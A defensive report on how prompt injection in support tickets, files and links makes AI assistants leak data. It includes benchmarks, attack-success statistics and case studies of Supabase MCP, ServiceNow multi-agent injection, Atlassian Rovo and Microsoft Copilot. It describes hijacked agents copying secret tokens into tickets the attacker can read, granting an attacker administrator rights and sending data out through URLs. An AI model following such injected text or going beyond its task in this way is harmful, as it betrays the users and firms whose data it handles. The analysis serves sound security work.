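The test of PERMIT used records from a medical administration system, with four roles and four permission levels within each role. The better of PERMIT's two variants leaked restricted information in none of the test cases with Llama 3.1 8B and in 2.5% with Qwen2.5-7B. When the rules were in the prompt instead, Llama leaked in 9.0% of cases and Qwen in 42.2%. When users falsely claimed administrator rights, Llama leaked in 1.0% of cases with PERMIT and in 14.0% with the rules in the prompt.

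PERMIT depends on other software to supply the correct permission. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend the method as an addition to access control, not a substitute. Their recommendation seems right, because in their tests the restricted details were already in the model's input. If a program had removed a patient's ID number before the record reached the model, the model couldn't have repeated it from the record. Removing named fields is easy, but removing restricted details from free-text notes is much harder, and PERMIT would be most useful there.

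All these methods would probably do worse against a determined opponent than they did in these experiments. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adapted its attacks to each of 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

These tests also differ from the case of the malicious support ticket. In the tests, the attacker is a user who lacks permission and tries to talk the model out of refusing. The manager whose assistant reads the ticket does have permission, so under Chain-of-Authorization the model would correctly write that the manager's labels cover the export tool. The outcome then depends on whether the model follows the ticket's instruction, which other experiments measure.

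### Injected instructions during authorized work

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from November 2026, measures how often injected instructions succeed during office work. It takes professional tasks from an earlier benchmark, GDPval, and adds attacks modeled on ones PromptArmor's researchers found in practice. In one type of task, an agent analyzes a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker may want to steal data, install ransomware or make unauthorized changes to a system. PromptArmor describes its test for success as deterministic, meaning the same outcome always gets the same verdict.

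The table shows 9 of the 22 models.

| Model | Maker | Attacks that succeeded | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
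| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The margins of error are too wide to rank Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with confidence, but the differences between generations are much clearer. Attacks succeeded about a quarter as often on GPT-6 Astra as on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the success rate on xAI's models fell by almost two-thirds from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7. These rates combine data theft with the other goals, so a model's rate for data theft alone could be higher or lower.

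PromptArmor works in AI vendor risk, so it benefits when companies worry about the AI products they buy. It also advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those of other benchmarks. Strong attacks are reasonable for a stress test, but their success rates do not predict how often an average malicious ticket would succeed. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates because the models faced the same benchmark.

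AI companies publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared two from spring 2026. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8, attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, the model had a robustness score of 0.963 for connectors, which link a model to outside services. That corresponds to an attack success rate of 3.7%. The earlier GPT-5.4-thinking had scored 0.998, or 0.2%, so a newer model is not always more resistant.

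*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 figures for GPT-6 Sol were 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. Indirect injection, the kind a support ticket would carry, therefore succeeded about once in 35 attempts.

The two companies' rates are not comparable because Anthropic's attacker rewrote its attacks in response to the model, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 test used attacks the company already knew. Even for a single model, the rate depends heavily on the test. In a public competition described by the security firm Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at a rate of 0.5%. But a single very strong attack from another Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's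 *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Reported failure rates also depend on how failures are counted. Alice, an AI safety vendor, runs every scenario three times and counts it as a failure if the model fails any run. A model with an independent 10% chance of failing each run would fail about 27% of scenarios by that measure.

These figures exclude leaks that happen without an attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out that agents can also expose sensitive information when a user makes a harmless request. Their paper, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, is a joint study by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes.

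### What a rate of 0.5% means over 500 attempts

A 0.5% success rate sounds low, but an attacker can file many tickets. If each exposure to an attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 500, this gives 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%. The chance passes 50% after 139 exposures. To keep it below 1% over 500 exposures, the firm would need a success rate of about 1 in 50,000 per exposure.

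A working role check in server code refuses a support worker's export request every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating it.

The calculation assumes that the exposures are independent, and the evidence suggests that they often are not. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% for ten, which is fairly close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. The hundred attempts succeeded about as often as 21 independent attempts would.

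One likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. If target *i* has success rate *pᵢ* and the average rate is *p*, then

average of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an attack always works on the assistants of 1 in 200 companies and never on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.5%. Repeating it 500 times against one randomly chosen company still gives a 0.5% chance of success, because every attempt has the same result. But an attacker who picks a company at random for each of the 500 attempts has a 92% chance of breaching at least one. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the danger to a single company while giving a fair estimate of the danger across many.

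Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of successful attacks may contain many copies of the same one. Five hundred copies of a failed attack are a much smaller threat than 500 different attacks. But repetition also hurts the defender. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) noted that a model's weights stay fixed between updates, so an attack that works can keep working until they change.

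Attackers can also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts. In Gray Swan's competition, participants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate for three weeks. If 500 exposures were equivalent to only 100 independent ones, roughly the reduction in the Opus 4.5 figures, the chance of at least one success at 0.5% each would be 39% instead of 92%. Even this lower, rough estimate is far too high for a control that protects every customer record.

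### How much better models and monitoring help

Supporters of better models can reply that a firm cares about its actual losses, which a control can reduce without being perfect. By Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8, safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Many attackers will give up or choose an easier target long before their 500th attempt.

Monitoring makes this reply stronger, because failed attacks leave evidence. Suppose a firm detects each failed attempt with probability *d* and then shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the firm detects them is

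*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

With *p* at 0.5%, a monitor that detects only one failed attempt in ten reduces the attacker's chance from 92% to about 5%. If it detects one in a hundred, the chance is 33%. A fairly weak monitor can therefore reduce the risk more than a large improvement in the model would, provided that the firm can shut the attacker out. Shutting the attacker out is difficult when anyone can file a ticket under a new name. The monitor also has to detect the attack before the export finishes.

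A firm also cannot assume that more training will keep lowering the rate. Zorz reports that training agents on more injection attacks made them easier to hijack. A firm would have to measure the rate again after every model update, and the new figure would still cover only the attacks in the test.

Better models and monitoring are worth having because they make a successful injection less likely in any task. But the manager's assistant can still export everything, and the firm can remove that power without waiting for a better model. It can require the manager to approve each bulk export outside the chat, or give the assistant that reads tickets no export tool. Either way, a hijacked model could not complete the export by itself.

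## Supabase, 2025: a support ticket read with full database rights

Withholding the export tool from an assistant protects the data only if none of its other tools can export it. Coding assistants often have such a tool, because developers let them run any database query. In mid-2025, the AI security firm General Analysis showed how a support ticket could make such an assistant copy a private table to a place where the ticket's author could read it.

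The demonstration used Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL (Postgres) databases, and Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. The assistant reached the database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside services. Under this standard, a program called an MCP server provides the model with a set of tools.

### A private table in a ticket thread

The example was a customer support system. According to Tansive, which makes software for running AI agents, the system's database had one table for tickets, one for the messages in them, and a private one for integration tokens. These tokens were API keys, which give a company's software access to other services.

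Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes an attacker who filed a support ticket containing instructions for the assistant. When a developer asked Cursor to list the latest tickets, the assistant followed those instructions and copied the contents of the token table into a new message on the ticket, which the attacker could read by opening it.

Supabase's MCP server has a tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes, and one query can return a whole table. A rule about which roles may export data would not have applied, because nobody used an export function. The database received an ordinary read followed by an ordinary write.

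No customer is known to have lost anything in this episode, although the subtitle of Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* calls it a data leak. Willison presents it as an imagined scenario, and Tansive calls the attack simulated. Supabase's reply that September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), stated that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through MCP. Supabase has an interest in saying so, and a real theft of this kind could easily go unnoticed because the queries would come from an authorized connection. The demonstration is good evidence that the attack was possible, but it doesn't show how often the attack would succeed.

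### Row-level security and the role that skips it

Postgres controls access to a table in two stages, according to Supabase's *Row Level Security*. Grants determine whether a role may perform an operation on the table. Row-level security policies then determine which rows the operation covers. A policy works like an extra condition that the database adds to every query. If a customer asks for all messages, the database returns only the messages on that customer's own tickets and doesn't report an error.

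Requests from an app's logged-in users run under a database role named `authenticated`. Another role, `service_role`, is for trusted server software. Its purpose is to bypass row-level security, according to Supabase's *Postgres Roles*.

Suppose a database holds 30 integration tokens and 9,000 support messages, four of which are on one customer's tickets. A policy lets customers read messages on their own tickets. The token table has row-level security turned on but no policy, so customers can't read any of it.

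| Query | Customer, as `authenticated` | Server software, as `service_role` |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 4 rows | 9,000 rows |
| All integration tokens | 0 rows | 30 rows |

A nightly job that counts every open ticket, for example, needs a role like this because one customer's rights would not cover them all. Supabase tells developers to keep the role on the server, where users cannot reach it. In the demonstration, the attacker never obtained the role's key, but the assistant that read the attacker's text used the role for its database connection.

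Supabase objected to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security, writing that the rules remain "fully enforced" and that this connection had operated at a higher privilege. Postgres applied its rules correctly, but those rules exempt `service_role`. Supabase writes in its troubleshooting page *Why is my service role key client getting RLS errors* that a client using this role's key always bypasses row-level security. A developer could therefore have written correct policies for every table and still lost the tokens.

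### Whose authority each step used

The table below traces the attack, assuming that the policies are the same as in the example above and that customers may also write to their own tickets.

| Step | Authority used | Effect of row-level security |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The attacker files a ticket | The attacker's, as a customer | Allows it |
| 2. The developer asks for the latest tickets | The developer's | None, as no query has run yet |
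| 3. The assistant reads the tickets | `service_role` | None, because the role is exempt |
| 4. The assistant reads the token table | `service_role` | None, because the role is exempt |
| 5. The assistant adds the tokens to the ticket | `service_role` | None, because the role is exempt |
| 6. The attacker opens the ticket | The attacker's, as a customer | Allows it |

Row-level security applied when the attacker wrote the ticket and read the reply, both of which customers are allowed to do. It had no effect in between, when the assistant moved the tokens from a table that customers can't read to one that they can.

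The developer had asked only for the tickets, which required access to the two ticket tables. But the connection had full rights to the database, and those rights applied to any query the model produced. Hardy's compiler had the same problem because its license let it write to any file in its directory.

Checking the developer's own permissions would not have helped, because a developer with full database rights is allowed to read the token table. Like the manager's export, this was a confused deputy only in the broader sense.

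### What read-only mode stops

Willison notes that most attacks of this type need a user to combine several MCP servers, one that holds private data and another that can send it out. Supabase's server did both, and the tickets supplied the untrusted text. The server's read-only mode blocks the route General Analysis used to get data out. The assistant can still read the tokens, but the database blocks it from adding them to the ticket.

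A restricted database user enforces read-only access more reliably than a server's own code, because the database rejects writes even if the code has a flaw. Supabase runs queries as a Postgres user without the right to write. Anthropic's reference MCP server for Postgres instead relied on its own code to keep each query read-only, and Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) reported that a query could escape this restriction. Anthropic had already archived the server, but people were still downloading the package about 21,000 times a week. According to Draxlr's *MCP Servers for SQL*, the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only restrictions in 14 such servers in July 2026.

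Read-only mode does not limit what the assistant can read. Supabase's API reference names the role for read-only queries `supabase_read_only_user`. Postgres has a built-in permission to read all tables, but according to PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles*, it does not include an exemption from row-level security. An administrator has to add that exemption separately. Supabase's database setup gives its read-only user both the permission and the exemption. If the MCP server uses this role, which seems likely, a query for all integration tokens still returns all 30.

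The assistant could then send the tokens out through any other tool that can reach an outsider, such as email. Willison called the risk enormous even with a read-only connection, and urged Supabase to warn developers more explicitly.

According to an earlier version of Supabase's instructions, the mode at first covered only the database tools, so an assistant could still create projects, for example. By July 2026, Supabase had extended it to the server's other tools for making changes, including the one that deploys edge functions. These small programs run on Supabase's servers and could send data elsewhere.

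Read-only mode may still allow indirect writes. Some Postgres functions run with the rights of the role that created them, so a query that appears only to read might change data by calling one. Developers who rely on read-only mode should check whether their database has such a function, particularly one that posts replies to tickets.

### Supabase's other measures

Supabase recommended several measures besides read-only mode. They differ in whether they remove the assistant's authority, the untrusted text or the way out.

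| Measure | What it removes | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The way out through the database | Access to read every table, and any way out through other tools |
| Limiting the server to one project | Authority over other projects | Everything in that project |
| Turning off groups of tools | Authority that the task doesn't need | The SQL tool, if the assistant needs it to read tickets |
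| Using a development database with invented data | Authority over real data, and usually customers' text | Other data and services that the assistant can reach |
| Marking returned text as untrusted | None of the three | All three, with a lower chance of success |
| Manual approval of each tool call | None of the three | All three, if the developer approves without reading |

Limiting the server to one project would not have prevented the attack, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same project. It would, however, have kept the assistant away from the developer's other databases.

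To mark text as untrusted, the server surrounds each query result with a warning to the model not to follow instructions inside it. A Supabase engineer wrote on Hacker News in July 2025 that the company had added these warnings a few weeks earlier and tested them on weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5. The published attacks stopped working, but the engineer called the warnings a mitigation and not a solution. By September, Supabase had also experimented with models that detect dangerous content and concluded that such guardrails were not enough on their own.

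Another commenter in the same discussion thought the MCP server was the wrong place for the security boundary. They proposed using one model context to read the tickets and another to run the database queries, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. Cursor had only one context, so developers could not set this up there. Supabase later recommended a similar separation to firms that run the whole system themselves, including the model.

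Manual approval could have stopped the demonstration. Cursor normally asks the user to accept each tool call, so a developer who had asked for tickets would have seen a query on the token table. But people who approve dozens of harmless queries a day tend to stop reading them. Supabase warned about this fatigue and about attacks that push the important part of a call off the screen.

Keeping the assistant away from production data, the live data of real customers, is the strongest of these measures. If the database holds no customer records, a hijacked assistant can't leak them from it, but the assistant also can't help with a real customer's ticket, which was the task in the demonstration. Supabase also acknowledged that many people who build software by instructing an AI have no separate development database and work directly on the live one. These people are also the least likely to have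 a security team to warn them against it.

### Changes by November 2026

In May 2026, Supabase still told developers not to connect the MCP server to production. By November, it allowed them to connect a production project when the task requires it, provided that they limit the server to that project, turn on read-only mode, restrict the tools and use the narrowest query that can answer the question. The new advice is more realistic, but it makes read-only mode more important because many more assistants may now be reading real data.

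The defaults do not fully match the advice. The sample configuration in the 2025 documentation Willison quoted was read-only and limited to one project. The sample in the November 2026 documentation includes neither restriction unless the developer selects it. A user complained in a feature request on Supabase's site that the setup screen for the Claude connector offered neither option, so people had to accept full write access across their organization or configure the connection by hand.

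Supabase has also added a confirmation prompt for SQL that it classifies as destructive. The prompt would probably not have interrupted the attack, because the attack only read one table and added a message to another. Some MCP clients can answer the prompt automatically, and Supabase warns developers not to treat a confirmation as proof that a person approved the action.

Supabase has made more progress on access tokens. In September 2025 it planned tokens with narrower permissions, and developers who create a token by hand can now limit it to one project and the permissions their tools need. But developers who register their own OAuth application for the server still have to grant it every available permission.

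### A role that can read only tickets

A narrower database role would have addressed the cause more directly. Supabase already advises developers to create a separate database user for each outside service. If the assistant had connected as a user with rights to only the two ticket tables, the developer would still have received the list of tickets, but Postgres would have rejected the query for the tokens, regardless of what the ticket contained or how the model responded.

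The MCP server's documented settings let a developer control read-only mode, the project, the tools and the confirmation prompts, but not the database role. A developer who wants a ticket-only role therefore needs another connection. Supabase has a separate MCP server for an app's users, which goes through the app's API. In 2025, Supabase planned to have that server use the app's existing permissions and row-level security policies, so a customer's assistant would get four messages instead of 9,000.

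Even a role limited to tickets leaves some risk. If the assistant can read all 9,000 messages and post replies, an injected instruction could make it copy other customers' messages into the attacker's ticket. The firm could prevent this by removing the right to post, or by limiting each run to one customer's tickets. Running the assistant with the user's own role is simpler, but offers little protection when the user is an administrator.

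## ServiceNow, 2025: a ticket that used an administrator's role

ServiceNow sells software that large organizations use to handle IT support tickets. Its AI agents normally run with the permissions of the person using them, unlike the assistant in the Supabase demonstration, which was exempt from all access rules. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni described how text in a ticket could still make these agents hand over data that the ticket's writer was not allowed to see. The attack worked because an administrator had asked the agents for help.

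### Two tickets and two agents

Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research at the time, tested two ready-made agents from Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features. One categorized incident tickets. The other, the Record management agent, could read, create and update tickets and other task records. Costello put both in a chat channel that only an administrator could use.

Costello also created a low-privileged user to play the attacker, who could file tickets but not read anyone else's. ServiceNow enforces such limits through access control lists (ACLs), which are rules that define what a user needs to perform an operation, such as a certain role. The attacker filed a ticket and put instructions for AI agents in its description. The administrator then asked the first agent to categorize that ticket.

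| Step | Who or what acts | Role that applies | What the access rules decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Try to open another user's ticket | Attacker | Low-privileged user | Deny |
| 2. File a ticket containing instructions | Attacker | Low-privileged user | Allow |
| 3. Ask for the new ticket to be categorized | Administrator | Administrator | Allow |
| 4. Read the new ticket | Categorizing agent | Administrator | Allow |
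| 5. Enlist a more capable agent | Categorizing agent | Administrator | Allow |
| 6. Read the other user's ticket | Record management agent | Administrator | Allow |
| 7. Copy its description into the attacker's ticket | Record management agent | Administrator | Allow |
| 8. Open the attacker's own ticket | Attacker | Low-privileged user | Allow |

The first and sixth steps involve the same ticket. The rules denied the attacker access to it but granted access to an agent running as the administrator, and both decisions were correct for the role in question.

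AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. An attacker stores instructions in a field, an agent working for someone else reads them later, and that agent uses other agents' tools to carry them out.

### Whose privileges an agent uses

ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* describes two identities a customer can choose for an agent. A "dynamic user", still the default in September 2026, has the roles of whoever started the agent. An "AI user" has a fixed set of roles. Neither setting takes account of the roles of the person who wrote the text the agent reads.

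The default prevents leaks like the one in which an agent fetched salary records for an employee who wasn't allowed to open them. An AI user with broad roles would bring that problem back. But the default doesn't protect against a ticket written by someone with fewer rights than the person who starts the agent, which is normal at a help desk. As in the Supabase case, this was a confused deputy only in the broader sense, since the administrator was entitled to read and change both tickets.

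Costello's channel was open only to an administrator, so under the default identity any hijacked agent in it would run as an administrator. ServiceNow warns that an agent's access rules determine only who may start it, not what it may do, and says this is a common source of confusion.

The default also affects the logs. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* lists accountability as one benefit of running tools as the logged-in user. But after this attack, an investigator reading the log would probably look at the administrator first, even though the instruction came from whoever wrote the ticket.

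### How one agent found another

The administrator's role supplied the authority for the copying, but the attack also needed an agent with the right tools. Three defaults let the first agent find one:

- The language model supported agent discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- Agents deployed to the same channel automatically joined the same team, and agents could call on others in their team.
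- Publishing an agent marked it as discoverable.

When an agent can't finish a task alone, a component called the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable discoverable agent, so the two agents didn't need a workflow connecting them. The categorizing agent could use every tool in its team, though an administrator who reviewed it by itself would have seen a harmless program for sorting tickets.

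The categorizing agent also had to read text written by strangers to do its job. In ServiceNow's *Example AI agent*, a version published as a model for customers, the agent fetches the incident's details, presents its recommendations and updates the record. It has instructions never to ask the user for input. This is convenient for a help desk with thousands of tickets, but it gives the administrator no natural opportunity to notice that the task has changed.

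ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout the test. AppOmni does not give a success rate, so the result shows that the protection could fail but not how often. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a threat model for systems with several agents, notes that messages between agents can also carry injected instructions, which defenses at the system's outer boundary don't detect.

### From one field to a bulk export

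The main demonstration moved one field of one ticket. A similar attack could export thousands of tickets, but this is an inference from the access available. The administrator could read them all, the Record management agent had a tool for reading them, and the access rules apply to each record separately, regardless of how many the agent has already read.

Other settings might slow such an export. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference*, from October 2025, gives a default limit of seven consecutive uses of the same tool. If each use returned one ticket and the agent stopped at the limit, copying 40,000 tickets would take more than 5,700 hijacked requests. The limit doesn't reliably cap volume, because it counts only consecutive uses and one use might return several records. But AppOmni's post doesn't report a test on that many tickets.

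AppOmni briefly describes two other results. In one, the injected text made an agent assign the administrator role to a malicious user. In the other, an agent emailed the contents of records to an outside address from a system set up to send email.

The role assignment is the more serious result for bulk export. A role check in server code works only if attackers can't edit the role records, but here an agent edited them for the attacker. The attacker could then log in as an administrator and use the ordinary export functions without another injection.

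Some press coverage went beyond what AppOmni had shown. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* illustrated the finding with an agent that sent a "full context export" of a case, including names, phone numbers and account identifiers, to an outside address. AppOmni's post contains no such scenario. MIT's AI Agent Index, which catalogs AI agents and their safety documentation, classifies AppOmni's work as risk research, not an incident report.

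### ServiceNow's response

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behavior was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks more clearly. Costello, too, described it to The Hacker News as the expected result of certain default settings, and said it "isn't a bug in the AI."

ServiceNow's position is defensible on the access rules, because each rule worked as configured. It is less convincing on the default settings, because AppOmni found that agents often joined the same team without users realizing it, and customers are unlikely to review a setting they don't know about.

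ServiceNow has since added a stronger control. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, wrote that role masking became a required part of an agent's configuration in the December 2025 release. It limits an agent to roles that its builder has approved. If *I* is the set of roles held by the person who starts the agent and *P* is the approved set, the agent runs with

roles(agent) = *I* ∩ *P*

ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management* already described role masking the day before AppOmni's publication, so the publication probably did not prompt the change. AppOmni's earlier private report may have contributed.

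ServiceNow removed the Record management agent from customers' systems in late 2025, after AppOmni reported a separate flaw that let outsiders impersonate users. By August 2026, it had documented an agent of the same name with tighter limits. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* lists two roles for data access: one made for the agent, and `itil`, the usual role for IT support staff. The agent therefore no longer receives the administrator role when an administrator starts it, which should prevent it from making anyone else an administrator. These limits would probably not stop the main demonstration, because support staff routinely read and update other people's tickets.

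### Asking the administrator to approve

AppOmni's first recommendation is supervised execution, in which a person must approve a tool's action before it runs. Customers set this separately for each tool, and ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* recommends it for sensitive or critical actions. A system setting, off by default, can override it and make whole workflows run without approval. AppOmni says the attacks succeed only when the tools run without supervision.

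However, Supabase's warning about approval fatigue applies here too. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

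Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated check that replaces the prompts. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, but that alone does not easily explain the decline over a session. The decline matters for a help desk, where an administrator might approve dozens of ticket updates in a day.

Even an attentive administrator may lack the information to refuse a harmful request. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied attacks whose final step looks harmless by itself. In their example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request shows no sign of a problem.

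They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt and had each person judge six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
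| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

With only 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The improvement from the first row to the last is much larger, but people still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

In the ServiceNow attack, the administrator might see a short prompt to approve the last agent action, an update to the attacker's ticket. The update would seem normal because the administrator had just asked an agent to work on that ticket. A useful prompt would have to show that the new text came from another user's ticket and that the attacker could read it once it was added.

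Approval still has some value. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent that sometimes went beyond its task. Those who decided on each action separately blocked more of the excess actions than those who set standing rules in advance, by 20 percentage points. Most of the standing rules required the agent to ask, and participants in that group had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead. The study had no outside attacker, but it suggests that replacing individual approvals with general rules written by users would not solve the problem.

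Supervision is likely to work best for actions that are rare and easy to recognize. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A twice-yearly prompt to approve an export of 40,000 records would probably get more attention than the fortieth ticket update of the day. The prompt would not stop an attacker who had taken over the administrator's session, because the attacker would be the one answering it. AppOmni used the impersonation flaw this way to approve a supervised tool's actions.

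### Separate teams and narrower tools

AppOmni also recommends dividing agents into teams that each contain only the agents for one task. If the categorizing agent had been in a different team from the Record management agent, the Orchestrator could not have offered it that agent, regardless of the ticket's text or the administrator's alertness. Separate teams are therefore more dependable than approval prompts. However, they prevent agents from helping one another across tasks, and because ServiceNow grouped agents automatically, administrators would have to check the teams whenever they deployed a new agent.

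AppOmni acknowledges that separation only limits the damage to what one team can do. An agent that can read and write to every ticket remains a risk, as does a database role limited to tickets, so a firm should also narrow the agent's tools. The categorizing agent needs to read one ticket and set its category, subcategory and affected equipment. If its tools can do only that, it cannot fetch another user's ticket or copy a description into the attacker's ticket.

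AppOmni's last recommendation is to monitor agents for actions that don't fit their original task. AppOmni sells a product for this, AgentGuard, which it announced on the day the research came out (AppOmni, 2025), so it benefits if customers find the attack alarming. But ServiceNow confirmed the underlying behavior, and customers can separate their teams and supervise their tools without buying anything from AppOmni.

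## Atlassian Rovo and Microsoft 365 Copilot: leaks within the user's own permissions

The ServiceNow attack depended on an administrator's role, but an assistant can also leak data from an ordinary employee's account. Atlassian's Rovo and Microsoft 365 Copilot search a company's documents and messages on an employee's behalf and use only what that employee may read. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly used web requests to get private data out of both products without bypassing those permissions.

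### A Rovo tool that opens web pages

Rovo is Atlassian's AI assistant for Jira, which companies use to track tasks and support tickets, and Confluence, which holds their internal documents. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described an attack that begins when a user uploads a file with hidden instructions that they found online, such as a guide to managing a backlog of tasks. The user asks Rovo to organize their Jira tickets, and Rovo searches Jira and Confluence as it should. It then follows the hidden instructions, adds the text of tickets and documents to a web address on the attacker's site, and opens that address.

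Opening a web page can leak data because the request sends the full address, and any data in it, to whoever runs the site. PromptArmor found nothing to stop Rovo from opening an address it had composed itself. Rovo did not ask the user for approval, and a user who reopened the chat later saw suggested ticket updates but no trace of the leak.

Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search in Rovo for the whole organization, but the attack still worked with web search off. Rovo uses one tool to get results from a search engine and another to open pages, and the setting left the page-opening tool available. An administrator who turned off web search could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer contacted outside websites. The page-opening tool is the more dangerous of the two for data theft, because it can contact a site that the attacker runs.

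Atlassian could restrict the tool to addresses that a search engine returned before Rovo read any private data, because such an address can't contain the text of a ticket. Data could still leak through images. PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays them in its answers, and an image's address can carry data in the same way.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23, 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked PromptArmor, but did not respond to several follow-up messages over more than two months. PromptArmor published its findings while the flaw was still open. Rescana, a security company, listed it as unresolved on August 5, 74 days after the report.

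Permission controls could not have stopped PromptArmor's attack, because the user had the right to read the tickets. Rovo lacked a control on where it could send them. *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, an earlier article on Atlassian's community forum, had argued that it could not be tricked, because Rovo is a layer around the language model that applies Atlassian's permission and safety controls before anything reaches the model.

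### A link that writes the user's message

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a second flaw, in which the attacker's instructions came from a link. Atlassian allowed links that opened Rovo with a message already in the chat. Rovo acted on the message as soon as the user clicked, without a warning or a request for confirmation. An attacker could write a message that Rovo would act on with the logged-in user's permissions.

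When Varonis asked Rovo what it could search, the list included Jira, Confluence, Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, databases and uploaded files. Companies can connect more than 50 other platforms to it. Varonis got data out using ResearchAgent, a Rovo feature that browses websites in several steps without further input from the user. Rescana instead describes getting data out through an image address that the attacker controls. Both routes are plausible, given PromptArmor's finding about images.

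Atlassian handled this report better. According to Rescana, it fixed the flaw on its own servers on July 8, 2026, about a month before Varonis published. PointGuard AI's *RovoBlast Turns Enterprise AI Search Into Data Exfiltration* found no public confirmation that anyone had exploited either Rovo flaw against a real company.

RovoBlast also exposes a weakness in simple provenance rules. Software can label an uploaded file as untrusted, so a rule could block any web request that stems from the file. But the text from the link appeared where the user's own message normally goes, so a rule that treats the user's messages as trusted would have allowed it. Atlassian would have to label such text as coming from a link, or wait for the user to read it and press a button.

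### Three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams, and retrieves relevant content from the user's mailbox, files and chats before answering a question. Three publications describe how outsiders could have used this retrieval to get data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) presented the first widely reported case. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described a flaw that sent data through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three further attacks in December 2026.

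| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public since | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| Source of the untrusted text | Email | Link | Email |
| What the user did | Asked Copilot a question | Clicked the link | Asked Copilot a question |
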